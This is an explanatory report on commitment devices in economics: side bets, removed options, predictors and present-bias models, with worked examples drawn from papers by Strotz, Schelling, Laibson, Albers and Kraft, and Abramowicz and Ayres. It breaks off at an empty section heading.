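# External commitment devices: how side bets, removed options and predictors bind later behaviour, and where they fail

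## Why an agent would restrict its own later choices

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses has to sail past the Sirens, whose singing draws sailors to their deaths. He wants to hear them and still get home. In the prose translation in LibreTexts' *Book XII*, the goddess Circe tells him to plug his crew's ears with wax and have the men tie him to the mast, and to have them tie him more tightly if he begs to be released. Ulysses expects the song to change what he wants, so while he is still out of earshot, he makes sure he won't be able to act on the new desire.

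A commitment device, as economists use the term, is an arrangement an agent sets up in advance to keep itself to a plan. It changes what the agent can do later, or what the agent gains or loses by doing it. Examples include a savings account that blocks withdrawals until a set date and a contract under which a dieter pays a friend for every missed target. This report calls the agent the planning self when it makes the plan and the acting self when it must carry the plan out. The two names refer only to the same agent at different times, but some economic models treat the agent as divided. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, complained that earlier writers on precommitment had never dealt directly with self-control, and later models in their line describe a far-sighted planner in conflict with a series of short-sighted doers.

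Whether an arrangement counts as a commitment device depends partly on why the agent made it. Bryan, Karlan and Nelson (2009), in their survey *Commitment Contracts*, found that they could not define the term in one line. A shopper who buys one chocolate bar instead of a box may be guarding against eating the whole box or may just want one bar, and the purchase alone doesn't show which. Their definition therefore requires that the risk to the plan come from the agent. It also excludes arrangements meant to influence other people, such as booking the opera to keep a husband away from a football match. The definition above includes both purposes, since the same contract can serve either.

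### Two reasons, two papers

The two purposes entered economics separately, in two papers of 1956. Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956) opens with Homer's lines about the ropes and then turns to household spending. Strotz argued that a man who divides a fixed sum over the coming years in the way that looks best to him today will generally not want that division later, even if everything turns out exactly as he foresaw.

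When people discount a pleasure according to how far off it is, the weight they give it changes as the date approaches. Champagne on 26 September may count for more as September draws near, though nothing about the champagne has changed. People will reliably want to keep to an earlier plan only if any two future dates keep the same relative weight as time passes. For example, someone who in 1956 divides money between 1957 and 1958 must still weigh those two years in the same proportion when 1957 arrives. Strotz proved that this holds for only one family of discount functions, in which every further year of delay multiplies the weight by the same constant *k*, so that a delay of *t* years carries a weight of *kᵗ*. With any other discount function, a person can later want to abandon their own plan.

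The change of preference at issue here involves no new information. Someone who calls off a run because of a sprained ankle, by contrast, has learned something and revised the plan sensibly. *"Eyes Open" Self-Control*, by the psychiatrist George Ainslie, likewise treats impulsiveness as a temporary preference for an option that is worse by the person's own usual standards, even though the person has learned nothing new about its value.

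Strotz thought a person who notices the pattern can do one of two things. The first is to precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for misbehaving later. The second, which he called consistent planning, is to give up on the ideal plan and choose the best plan one will actually follow. He thought precommitment was common and gave the example of his own salary, which he took in twelve instalments instead of nine although he could have used the interest. He was puzzled that people did not precommit more, and he attributed this to uncertainty, because people who do not know their future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep their options open.

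*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) approaches self-binding through negotiation. Its central example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller knows what it is worth to him, so his announcement that he will go no higher carries little weight. He then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he does. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, more than the house is worth to him. If the seller can see the bet and cannot get it cancelled, the seller has to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

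The buyer's tastes don't change. His plan is at risk because the seller correctly believes he would give way, and the bet works by making that belief false. A secret bet would therefore be worse than useless. Schelling called the device "a needless surrender of flexibility" unless the seller can see and understand it. Ulysses, by contrast, benefits just as much from his ropes if nobody hears about them.

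### Present bias

Strotz's argument allows many patterns of discounting. Most later work uses a very simple one, which Phelps and Pollak devised in 1968 to describe how one generation cares about the next, and which David Laibson applied to a single person in the 1990s. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, named the resulting tastes "present-biased preferences". If *uₜ* is the person's well-being in period *t*, then in that period the person tries to maximise

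*uₜ* + β(δ*uₜ₊₁* + δ²*uₜ₊₂* + δ³*uₜ₊₃* + …).

The factor δ represents ordinary, time-consistent impatience. The factor β, between 0 and 1, represents present bias by shrinking every cost and benefit that is not immediate. When β equals 1, there is no present bias and the model reduces to Strotz's consistent case.

Suppose a task costs 6 on the day the agent does it and brings a benefit of 10 later. Let β be 0.5 and δ be 1, so that only the bias matters. The day before, both the cost and the benefit are in the future, so β halves both. The task is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) = +2, and the agent plans to do it. On the day itself, the cost is immediate and counts in full, but β still halves the benefit. The task is now worth −6 + 0.5 × 10 = −1, and the agent drops the plan. The same reversal occurs whenever the cost is smaller than the benefit but larger than β times the benefit, which here means any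 cost between 5 and 10.

A β of 0.5 is more extreme than researchers usually find. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at about 0.94 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.75 for rewards other than money. Present bias for effort fell between the bias for money and the bias for things like real consumption. At 0.75 the agent would carry out the task above, since −6 + 7.5 is positive, and would abandon only tasks that cost between 7.5 and 10. So a typical bias disrupts only plans whose costs are fairly close to their benefits.

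The model does not settle which self is right. Bryan and colleagues take no stand on how to decide, but they illustrate the difficulty with a runner who, just before a ten-mile training session, signs a contract to pay a friend $1,000 if she walks any of it. She may be protecting a good plan from a passing weakness, or she may have forgotten how much running hurts, in which case the self on the road knows better than the self who signed. Economists commonly judge by the long-run view, which leaves out β, but Bryan and colleagues point out that this is an assumption that is hard to test. Strotz thought the person over time was "an infinity of individuals", with no neutral standpoint among them. As a practical rule, he suggested trusting people's decisions about dates that are not close at hand.

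### Knowing one's own bias

An agent will look for a commitment device only if it expects to need one. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) represents this expectation with a second number, β̂ ("beta-hat"), the β that the agent believes it will have in future. A sophisticated agent has β̂ = β and predicts its own behaviour correctly. A naive agent has β̂ = 1 and believes that its bias will be gone by tomorrow. A partially naive agent has β̂ between β and 1, so it knows that it will be biased but underestimates how much.

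In the example, the agent forecasts that on the day the task will be worth −6 + 10β̂. The sophisticated agent forecasts −1, so it expects to drop the task and would give up as much as 2 the evening before to prevent that. The naive agent forecasts +4 and sees nothing to prevent. A partially naive agent with β̂ at 0.7 forecasts +1 and makes the same mistake. With β̂ at 0.55 it forecasts −0.5, so it wants help but may settle for a penalty that it wrongly believes is big enough. In lecture slides for an MIT course, *Psychology and Economics*, Schilbach (2020) lists both errors, passing up a device that would help and taking one that does not. He also says that a device is useful only if the person has a self-control problem and at least partly knows it, the device works, and the person believes that it works.

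An agent that foresees its own lapses but has no means of binding itself can end up worse off than one that wrongly expects to resist. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) call the first agent sophisticated and the second naive, and compare how they handle unpleasant tasks with later benefits and treats with later drawbacks. Sophistication helps with unpleasant tasks, because the agent sees what delay will lead to, but it can do harm with treats. If the best plan is to hold out until the last day, a sophisticated agent knows that it will give in shortly before then. This gives it less reason to hold out on the day before that, and so on backwards, until it gives in almost at once. A naive agent expects to resist, so it sometimes waits longer.

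### What changes at the moment of action

External arrangements can influence the acting self by changing its payoffs or its set of choices. In a side bet, the agent agrees with another party, the counterparty, to lose something of value, the stake, if it departs from the plan. Every option stays open, but the payoffs change. Option removal, as with Ulysses at the mast, makes the unwanted act impossible or unavailable. Bryan and colleagues treat this as the limiting case of a penalty, in which the penalty for the unwanted act is infinite. In practice the two differ, because an agent with a side bet can still lapse and lose the stake.

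The third arrangement involves a predictor, a being or mechanism that reliably forecasts what the agent will do and rewards or punishes it based on the forecast. Philosophers often call it Omega, and Newcomb's problem is the best-known case. Suppose that on the evening before the task, a predictor pays the agent 3 if it forecasts that the agent will do the task, and nothing otherwise. Nothing the agent does the next day can change whether it was paid. The table gives the values on the day of the task, with β = 0.5 as before and a stake of 4 that the agent would have to pay at once.

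| Arrangement | Doing the task | Dropping the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | 0 |
| Side bet | −1 | −4 |
| Option removal | −1 | not available |
| Predictor's payment, already made or withheld | −1 | 0 |

The last row matches the first because the acting self faces the same choice with a predictor as without one, even though agents of the kind that do the task collect 3 and agents of the kind that drop it collect nothing. A predictor therefore gives the agent a reason to want a commitment device, but is not one itself by the definition given earlier. An agent that signs a side bet and shows it to the predictor before the forecast can expect both to be paid and to do the task.

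These devices are all external to the agent, meaning that they still stand in its way if it changes its mind when the time comes to act. Ropes and signed contracts do this, but a private resolution does not, because the agent can revoke it without anyone's help. Willpower, the effort of resisting at the moment of temptation, changes nothing outside the agent. Ainslie's account of self-control without outside devices relies on self-prediction and on contracts that a person makes with himself and enforces himself. Habits, which come from training, are different again. Strotz thought that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that upbringing trains them into thrift. In some people the training changes their tastes, and they no longer need devices. Others only learn to behave consistently, and they occasionally lapse into what he called "splurges, binges, and extravagances".

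Resolutions alone seem to have a poor record, though Bryan and colleagues call the evidence light. They cite a study of 3,000 people who made New Year's resolutions in 2007, of whom 52% were confident of success and 12% succeeded. Those figures do not show that a contract would have done better. Between resolutions and external devices are what the survey calls soft commitments, whose only penalty is psychological. One example is a separate savings account labelled "Hawaiian Vacation". The label is external, but the saver can move the money with no penalty except perhaps a pang, and the standard models do little to explain why that should matter.

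### Kinds of evidence

A formal model shows what follows if an agent discounts and forecasts in a certain way, but not how many people do so. Thought experiments with predictors address what a rational agent ought to choose in situations that hardly anyone has faced. Laboratory experiments let researchers control the temptation and see who asks for a device, though mostly for small stakes and over short periods. Field trials that offer a device to randomly chosen people can measure how the offer affects saving, smoking or exercise. Take-up, the share of people who accept the offer, is harder to interpret and may be a poor count of the sophisticated. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment on gym attendance with 1,248 participants, about half of the people who accepted contracts to go more often also accepted contracts to go less often, and take-up had little to do with how present-biased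 people were or believed themselves to be. Records from contract websites and gambling bans show how people use devices outside experiments, but those people chose to sign up and may well have been the ones readiest to change.

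## Models of penalties and removed options

### How large a stake must be

In the previous section's example, an agent with β = 0.5 drops a task that costs 6 and brings 10 later, because on the day it values the task at 0.5 × 10 − 6 = −1. A side bet gets the agent to do the task only if losing the stake feels worse than that. If the agent has to pay immediately, any stake above 1 is enough. If it pays later, β halves the stake just as it halves the benefit, so the stake has to exceed 2. In general, a task with immediate cost *c* and later benefit *b* needs a stake above *c* − β*b* if the agent pays immediately, and above (*c* − β*b*)/β if it pays later.

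A sophisticated agent that is sure of the costs gets the same result whether it stakes 1.01 or 1,000. It does the task, forfeits nothing and gains 4 on the long-run view.

The partially naive agent that expects its β to be 0.55 thinks a stake just over 0.5 will be enough, and it puts up 0.75 to be safe. On the day, doing the task feels like −1 and dropping it costs 0.75, so the agent drops the task and loses the stake. Without the contract, it would still have dropped the task but kept the 0.75.

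A smaller mistake about β can lead to a larger loss. Suppose the agent always stakes the least it thinks will work. If it believes β is 0.51, it stakes about 0.9 and loses it, and if it believes β is 0.59, it loses only about 0.1. If it believes β is 0.6 or higher, it sees no problem and signs nothing. Only an agent that knows its β exactly collects the 4, and the slightest overconfidence turns that gain into a loss of nearly 1. The jump arises because the task is all or nothing while the stake can be any size, so a stake that is slightly too small fails to get any of the task done.

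John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, proved a version of this for saving. Her agent earns 1 in each of two periods and wants something that costs *p*, which is more than 1, so it must put aside *p* − 1 from the first period's income. Owning the thing is worth *b*, and in each period there is a probability λ that the income never arrives. The smallest penalty that makes the agent save is

*D*min = (*p* − 1) − β[λ(*p* − 1) + (1 − λ)(*b* − 1)],

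which is the cost of saving today less β times what saving brings tomorrow. A fully sophisticated agent chooses exactly this penalty or no contract at all. It turns the contract down if its bias is very strong, since it would then need a heavy penalty and would have to pay it whenever its income failed. A partially naive agent that signs always chooses a smaller penalty, always defaults, and ends up worse off by the amount of the penalty. Among agents that know they cannot save unaided, the more naive ones are also the keener to sign, because a contract with a small penalty looks cheap.

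A bank could respond by refusing contracts with small penalties. In John's model, this helps a partially naive agent if the minimum penalty is high enough to make the agent keep the contract or to deter it from signing one. If the minimum is higher than the penalty the agent would have chosen but lower than the one it needs, the agent still defaults and pays more.

An agent that knows it is unsure of its own β would add a margin to the penalty, and John finds that agents who are unsure but right on average sign less often, choose higher penalties and rarely default. So the failure requires beliefs that lean towards optimism. Such beliefs can survive experience, because someone can know from many years of trying that they don't save on their own without having learned how they behave under a contract.

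### When keeping to the plan is a mistake

An enormous stake would solve the problem if breaking the plan were never sensible. But suppose there is a 0.2 probability that the task will cost 14 on the day, so that doing it brings a net loss of 4. The table compares several arrangements for the agent with β = 0.5 from the long-run view, assuming the agent pays any stake at once.

| Arrangement | Ordinary day (probability 0.8) | Bad day (probability 0.2) | Expected value |
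|---|---|---|---|
| None | drops the task, 0 | drops the task, 0 | 0 |
| Stake of 0.75 | drops it and pays, −0.75 | drops it and pays, −0.75 | −0.75 |
| Stake of 1.5 | does it, +4 | drops it and pays, −1.5 | 2.9 |
| Stake of 8 | does it, +4 | drops it and pays, −8 | 1.6 |
| Option removal | does it, +4 | does it, −4 | 2.4 |
| Contract that excuses bad days | does it, +4 | drops it, 0 | 3.2 |

A stake of 1.5 beats removing the option to skip, because the agent can still forfeit the stake and skip the task on a bad day. A stake of 8 is worse than removal, because on a bad day the acting self values the task at −14 + 5 = −9 and forfeits 8 to avoid it, although doing the task would have meant a loss of only 4 on the long-run view. Once the stake passes 9, the agent does the task even on bad days, so the side bet has the same effect as removing the option.

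Removal works for any value of β, but the partially naive agent turns it down. It expects its stake of 0.75 to work and bring 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 0.75 = 3.05, which it prefers to the 2.4 from removal. The stake fails, and the agent is certain to lose the 0.75. A larger stake protects against misjudging one's own β. A stake of 1.5 works for any β above 0.45, and a stake of 3 works for β down to 0.3 but lowers the expected value to 2.6. Removal is worse than having no device if the probability of a bad day is above one half.

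The contract that excuses bad days is the best one, but it requires someone other than the agent to confirm that the day was bad. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study the case where nobody can. Their agent divides a sum of money between spending *c* now and saving *k* for later. A random need θ, which only the agent observes, multiplies the value of spending now. The planning self wants to maximise the average of θ*U*(*c*) + *W*(*k*), where *U* and *W* are the well-being from spending now and later, while the acting self maximises θ*U*(*c*) + β*W*(*k*). Before the need is known, the planning self can rule out any combinations of *c* and *k*, and the acting self then chooses from the rest.

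An acting self with need θ chooses as the planning self would with the larger need θ/β. Suppose that β is 0.8 and that needs never exceed 1.5. An acting self with a need of 1.3 wants as much as the planning self would grant for a need of about 1.6, which never occurs. The same is true of every need above 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so in that range the planning self gains nothing by letting spending rise with need. Amador and colleagues conclude that the best rule gives the same allowance to every need above a cutoff that is itself below 1.2. This amounts to a minimum-savings rule, under which the agent must save a set amount and may spend or save the rest. The stronger the bias, the higher the minimum. An agent could implement the rule by putting part of its money in an account that blocks early withdrawals.

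Amador and colleagues call penalties "money burning" because they leave the agent with less than its budget allows. They found that a minimum without penalties is the best arrangement only if the probability of different needs does not fall too steeply as needs rise. Nearly all distributions meet this condition when the bias is weak. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, later corrected two of the original results. They showed that the best contract can include penalties even when there are only two possible needs, and that the penalty can fall on the agent in the state of greatest need. Similarly, in the table above, the agent with the stake of 1.5 pays on exactly the days when it most needs to escape.

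Not every sophisticated agent wants an exit. *Self Control and Commitment*, by Beshears, Choi and colleagues, shows that such agents can prefer the account that is hardest to withdraw from, even though they face unpredictable needs they cannot insure against. The acting self may also use an exit that carries a penalty too often, as it does with the stake of 8.

### Projects with many steps

In a longer project, removing or penalising one step also changes how attractive the others look. *Time-Inconsistent Planning* (Kleinberg and Oren, 2014) represents a project as a graph in which points are states of progress and arrows are the steps between them, each with a cost. At every point, the agent picks the route to the end with the lowest perceived cost, counting the next step in full and multiplying the cost of all later steps by β. It takes the next step, then recalculates its route. The agent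 is naive, so it never expects to change its route. It quits if even the lowest perceived cost exceeds β times the reward at the end. Removing an option deletes an arrow, and a penalty raises an arrow's cost.

A deadline is the simplest way to remove an option. *Motivating Time-Inconsistent Agents* (Albers and Kraft, 2016) gives the example of Alice, who will get one euro for washing the family car. The car gets dirtier each day, so washing it on day *i* takes effort worth *i*/50 euros. Her β is 1/3, so each day she compares the effort of washing the car now with a third of tomorrow's slightly greater effort, and she puts it off. On day 50 she sees that the job will soon take more effort than the euro is worth, and she gives up. If her parents remove the option of waiting past day 16, she washes the car on day 16, because the effort is 0.32 and the reward feels like 0.33. A deadline one day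 later would fail, since the effort would then be 0.34.

Removing an option can also backfire, even if the person would never have used it. Albers and Kraft (2017), in *On the Value of Penalties in Time-Inconsistent Planning*, describe another Alice, a student with the same β. To pass a course she must either hand in homework every week, which takes 1 unit of effort each time, or give a single presentation, which takes 3. Passing is worth 6 to her, which feels like 2 while it lies in the future. Giving the presentation today would therefore take more effort than passing seems worth. Homework today and a presentation next week feels like 1 + 3/3 = 2, which is just acceptable, so she does the homework. The next week she reasons the same way. In a ten-week course she never gives the presentation and puts in 10 units of effort instead of 3. But if the professor abolished the presentation, the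 course would feel like 1 + 9/3 = 4 in the first week, and she would drop out at once.

Penalties can leave such options in view while making them slightly less attractive. Albers and Kraft measured the benefit by comparing the smallest final reward that gets the agent to the end under each method. They proved that the best removals need at most 1/β times as much reward as the best penalties. Let *d* be the full cost of the cheapest route. If the designer deletes everything else, the remaining route never looks more costly than *d*, so a reward of *d*/β is enough. Penalties only add cost, so with them the project looks at least as costly as β*d* from the start, and the agent won't begin for a reward below *d*. Dividing *d*/β by *d* gives the bound of 1/β.

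The other half of the argument is a project in which the gap is that large. With β = 1/3, one version has 2,700 tiny steps that each cost about 0.0067, and from every point there is also a shortcut whose first step costs nothing and whose second step costs 3. The shortcut always appears to cost 3/3 = 1, so the agent takes it, then faces the full cost of 3 and continues only if the reward is at least 9. Deleting shortcuts doesn't lower that figure, because the agent will take any shortcut still within reach, and if the designer deletes enough of them to prevent this, the long route looks too costly. If the designer instead adds a penalty of 0.1 for entering a shortcut, entering one immediately appears to cost 1.1, while taking one tiny step and entering the next shortcut appears to cost about 1.04. The agent therefore keeps taking tiny steps and finishes the project for a reward of 3.3. As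 the penalty shrinks, the necessary reward approaches 3, a third of what removal requires.

This works well for the designer but very badly for the agent. The 2,700 steps take 18 units of effort in all, and the agent completes them for a reward of 3.3 because it always believes that it is about to take the shortcut. From a long-run perspective, it should never have started. Albers and Kraft say in the earlier paper that they want to minimise the reward, not the agent's effort, and they give an example of a family that exploits the difference. The parents offer Alice ten euros if she washes the car, at an effort of 1, and then also cleans her room, at an effort of 6. She washes the car because the whole plan looks worthwhile, but then finds the room too much effort, so the family gets a clean car without paying. An agent that designs its own device would judge it by a different criterion.

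#### Penalties that nobody pays

If the designer already knows which route the agent should follow, a simple algorithm that Albers and Kraft call "path and fence" can set the fees. It starts at the last point before the end and works backwards. At each point it compares how costly the next step on the route looks to the agent with how costly each exit looks, and it adds a fee to every tempting exit so that leaving looks slightly worse than staying. The graph has no loops, so a fee at an early point cannot affect the choices at later ones. The agent then follows the route to the end without paying a fee. The reward needed to keep the agent on the route is almost as small as any set of fees could make it.

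Albers and Kraft's *The Price of Uncertainty in Present-Biased Planning* (2017), a companion paper, shows how small such a fee can be, using the example of two runners who have two weeks to train for a race. An easy workout costs 1 in either week, and a hard one costs 3 in the first week and 9 in the second. The race costs 13 after two easy weeks, 1 after two hard ones and 16 after one of each, and finishing it is worth 27. One runner, Bob, has a β of 0.51. In the first week, he perceives a total cost of 8.10 for training hard in both weeks and 8.14 for taking the easy workout in both, so he starts hard. In the second week, the perceived cost is 1 + 0.51 × 16 = 9.16 if he switches to the easy workout and 9.51 if he does another hard one, so he switches. He then faces a race that costs 16 for a reward that feels like 13.8, and he quits. A fee of 0.5 for switching raises 9.16 to 9.66, so he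 keeps training hard, finishes the race and never pays the fee. The other runner, whose β is 0.49, takes the easy workout in both weeks and finishes without a fee.

Finding the best design for an arbitrary project is much harder than checking one. Deciding whether a given reward can be made to work is NP-complete, both for removals and for penalties. A fast general method would therefore also solve a huge class of problems for which no fast method is known, and would show that P = NP. The two devices differ in how closely a fast method can approximate the best answer. For removals in a project with *n* states, Albers and Kraft report that no fast method can guarantee a reward within a factor of √*n*/3 of the smallest possible one unless P = NP, so the barrier grows with the size of the project. For penalties, they give a fast method that always comes within a factor of 2, and they show that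 no fast method can guarantee a factor of 1.08192 or better unless P = NP. These limits describe the worst cases over all possible graphs, and Alice's parents can still find a good deadline with a pocket calculator.

#### What the task graphs assume

The results about fences assume a naive agent, costs that everyone knows in advance, and a designer who knows β and sets the fees. A naive agent would never ask for a fence, so someone else has to want one. That person may have other interests. In *How to guide a present-biased agent through prescribed tasks?* (2024), an employer-like principal deletes options so that the agent completes the tasks the principal cares about. The fees also go unpaid only when costs are certain. The agent with the stake of 1.5 pays one time in five, even if the stake is well chosen.

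Albers and Kraft later relaxed the assumption that the designer knows β exactly. They show that if the designer knows only a range that contains β, penalties that work for the whole range require at most twice the reward needed for a single value. If β can also change from one step to the next, no fixed multiple is enough, and the extra reward may grow with the ratio of the highest to the lowest β in the range.

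Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, put agents that know about their bias into the same graphs. When the agent has to finish and wants to minimise its total cost, a fully sophisticated one incurs at most 1/β times the minimum. A naive agent's cost can exceed the minimum by an amount that grows exponentially with the size of the project. An agent that underestimates its bias even slightly can do as badly as a naive one, while an agent that overestimates it keeps a bounded loss. Choosing a stake involves a similar asymmetry, because setting it slightly too low ruins the plan but setting it slightly too high does little harm. Sophisticated agents are less protected when they collect rewards along the way, and may end up with a tiny fraction of what was available. Kleinberg and colleagues show that deleting a small, well-chosen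 share of the arrows greatly improves this worst case.

Ma, Meir and colleagues (2020), in *Penalty Bidding Mechanisms for Allocating Resources and Overcoming Present Bias*, add uncertain costs and let participants set their own penalties. Their scheme is meant for businesses such as a Boston cycling studio that had 40 to 50 no-shows and late cancellations a day. Everyone who wants a place bids the highest no-show penalty they would accept, and the places go to the highest bidders. Each winner then picks a penalty no lower than the highest losing bid. Sophisticated winners can choose a higher penalty to bind themselves more tightly, and naive winners still get a commitment device because every place carries a penalty. In simulations, the scheme filled more places than an ordinary auction and left participants better off overall, with the most present-biased gaining the most.

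### Why biased agents may turn devices down

Laibson (2015), in *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, quantified Strotz's puzzle about why precommitment is rare, using a model of a chore that the agent can do on any day. The effort required varies randomly from day to day, and each day of delay causes a fixed loss. Before the first day, the agent may bind itself to a deadline at no charge. Nobody else can observe how busy the agent is on a given day, so the deadline cannot be adjusted for busy days.

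Laibson set β at 0.7, the average effort cost at $20 (about an hour's wage) and the cost of delay at $5 a day. If the effort cost is spread evenly between $0 and $40, a fully sophisticated agent declines the free deadline. The deadline would make it act on the first day, at an average cost of $20. Without the deadline, the agent waits for a day when the chore costs less than roughly $15, and its total expected cost, including delays, is about $16. That is about $4 less than with the deadline and only about $1 more than an agent with no bias would expect.

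A deadline is attractive only in a limited range of cases. If effort varies a lot from day to day, the agent wants to be free to choose its day. If delay is very expensive, it will act at once without a deadline. Partial naivety narrows the range, since an agent that expects its β to be 0.85 expects to procrastinate less. Even a small price nearly eliminates it. In Laibson's model, if setting up the contract costs $5, a sophisticated agent with a $20 chore buys it only if effort and delay costs are both nearly fixed and small, or if effort has a standard deviation above about $92. For a partially naive agent, a price of $3.53 is enough to eliminate the first case.

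The result depends on the agent being able to try again tomorrow. In the example with the stake, the agent has one chance to do the task and a lapse loses the whole benefit, so a sophisticated agent would pay a lot for a device. Laibson leaves open how many real situations are like this. But in his model, people can be biased, fully aware of it and still sensible to refuse a free device, contrary to a common inference. In a later paper, *Private Paternalism, the Commitment Puzzle, and Model-Free Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018), he suggests that naive people can end up under useful rules without ever wanting to be bound, because they join organisations whose members have done well in the past.

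### Temptation that hurts even when resisted

In all the models so far, removing an option changes nothing if the agent would not have taken it and does not expect to take it. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, built a rival theory in which removing such an option can help. In their example, someone decides in the morning where to have lunch. She would like to eat a vegetarian dish, but she knows that by noon she will crave a hamburger. Even if she is strong enough to order the vegetarian dish, she may prefer a restaurant without hamburgers, because resisting is unpleasant.

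The theory gives each meal two values. The first, *u*, is how good the meal is by the standards of the morning, and the second, *v*, is how tempting it is at noon. The value of a menu *A* is

*U*(*A*) = max over *A* of [*u* + *v*] − max over *A* of *v*.

At lunch the person picks the meal with the highest *u* + *v*. The cost of self-control is the highest *v* on the menu minus the *v* of the meal she picks, and the menu is worth the *u* of that meal minus this cost. Suppose the vegetarian dish has *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and the hamburger has *u* = 2 and *v* = 2. With both on the menu she chooses the dish, since 5 is more than 4, and the menu is worth 5 − 2 = 3. A menu with only the dish is worth 5, and one with only the hamburger is worth 2. Removing the hamburger from the full menu is therefore worth 2 to her, though she eats the same lunch either way. If the hamburger's *v* were 4, she would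 choose it, the full menu would be worth only 2, and removing the hamburger would be worth 3.

Gul and Pesendorfer derived this formula from four conditions on how people rank menus. Three are standard in the theory of choice under risk. The fourth, "set betweenness", requires that if menu *A* is at least as good as menu *B*, the two combined rank somewhere between them. This amounts to assuming that only the most tempting item matters. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge that this rules out some plausible cases, such as a buffet where the temptations add up, or a person who cannot predict which craving they will have.

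The theory also changes how removing an option compares with penalizing it. A fine just big enough to stop her ordering the hamburger may leave the craving as strong as ever, and then she still has the strain of resisting it. To do as much good as removal, the fine would have to make the hamburger less tempting too. It is also clearer whose interests count. In Strotz's model a person's selves disagree, so removing an option that one of them wants is not clearly an improvement, whereas Gul and Pesendorfer's diner has the same preferences throughout the day and is better off without the temptation.

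The two approaches can give similar results. When self-control becomes too difficult, the diner always gives in and behaves as Strotz's agent would. Amador and colleagues used a version of the self-control theory with random needs and again arrived at minimum-savings rules, under a similar condition on how those needs are distributed. But the theory makes the low demand for commitment devices harder to explain, because it gives even people with good self-control a reason to want them.

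## Side bets as contracts: pricing, enforcement and release

A forfeited stake simply disappears in the previous section's models. In an actual side bet, it goes to a counterparty, who gains if the agent fails and can bargain with the agent before the bet comes due.

The simplest side bet is a forfeit, in which the agent promises to pay if it fails and gets nothing in return. In lecture slides, Laibson (2018) gives the example of an author who promises to pay three people $1,000 each if a paper draft isn't ready by 11:59 pm on Friday.

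### Selling the right to the forfeit

*Compensating Commitments* (Abramowicz and Ayres, 2010) proposes a cheaper arrangement than a plain forfeit. Its example is someone who wants to lose thirty pounds in a year and has a 10% chance of succeeding unaided, or 40% with $10,000 at stake. Under a plain forfeit, she has a 60% chance of losing the $10,000, an expected loss of $6,000, and her chance of success rises by 30 percentage points. The forfeit is worthwhile only if losing the weight is worth more than $20,000 to her, even if dieting takes no effort.

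With what Abramowicz and Ayres call a compensating commitment bond, she sells the right to the forfeit. A buyer who agrees with her about the odds should pay almost $6,000 for a 60% chance of receiving $10,000. In general,

price = stake × (1 − *P*),

where *P* is the probability that she succeeds with the stake in place. A buyer who mistakenly used her unaided chance of 10% would pay up to $9,000 and lose $3,000 on average.

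The payment doesn't weaken her incentive, because she keeps it whatever happens and failure still costs her $10,000. Overall, she comes out $6,000 ahead if she succeeds and $4,000 behind if she fails, which averages zero at her odds. In practice, the buyer will deduct something from the payment for risk and the trouble of collecting, and she has to bear the uncertainty herself.

Selling the right to the forfeit also changes the previous section's comparison of stakes, where the agent forfeited on the one day in five when the task was a mistake. A buyer would pay 0.3 for the right to collect a forfeited stake of 1.5, and 1.6 for a stake of 8. With the sale price included, each contract is worth 3.2 to the agent, up from 2.9 for the smaller stake and 1.6 for the larger. The ideal contract that excuses bad days is also worth 3.2, but selling the forfeit doesn't require anyone to check whether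 the day was bad.

### Three ways to arrange the payments

Abramowicz and Ayres call the bond just described the ex ante version. In the ex post version, the buyer pays only if the dieter succeeds. Let *I* be the total incentive, the gap between how well off she is after success and after failure. If the buyer pays *C* on success and she pays *F* on failure, then *C* + *F* = *I*, and the bet is fair when *P* × *C* = (1 − *P*) × *F*. Substituting *I* − *C* for *F* gives *C* = (1 − *P*) × *I*. With an incentive of $10,000 and a 40% chance of success, the buyer pays $6,000 on success and she pays $4,000 on failure.

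The wager version is the ex ante bond with a deposit. She hands over $10,000 at the start and receives the $6,000 price, so she pays a net $4,000. If she loses the weight, she gets the $10,000 back.

| Version | At signing | After success | After failure | Total if she succeeds | Total if she fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex ante | +$6,000 | 0 | −$10,000 | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
| Ex post | 0 | +$6,000 | −$4,000 | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |
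| Wager | −$4,000 | +$10,000 | 0 | +$6,000 | −$4,000 |

In every version, success is worth $10,000 more than failure at the end of the year, but the versions differ in who has to trust whom. An ex ante buyer must collect $10,000 from a dieter who may have spent the $6,000 long ago, while under a wager the dieter must trust the buyer to pay her. A dieter who hates losses might work hardest to avoid a $10,000 forfeit. But if she doesn't think of the $6,000 as her own money, forfeiting $10,000 may feel like losing only $4,000, and a wager she has already paid for may motivate her more.

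Present bias widens the gap between the versions. Suppose her β is 0.5 and she knows that her chance of success is 40%. At signing, the ex ante bond feels worth $6,000 − 0.5 × 0.6 × $10,000 = $3,000. The ex post version feels worth nothing, and the wager feels like a loss of $2,000. If she is naive and puts her chance at 80%, the ex ante bond feels worth $5,000.

Abramowicz and Ayres see it as an advantage that even a naive agent will sign an ex ante bond for the cash, since the forfeit will begin to motivate the agent as the date approaches. But the cash would appeal just as much to someone with no interest in losing weight, who could use the bond as a loan. Bryan and colleagues exclude contracts that pay the agent in advance from their definition of a commitment device, because the agent may simply want the money.

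### What the bids imply about success

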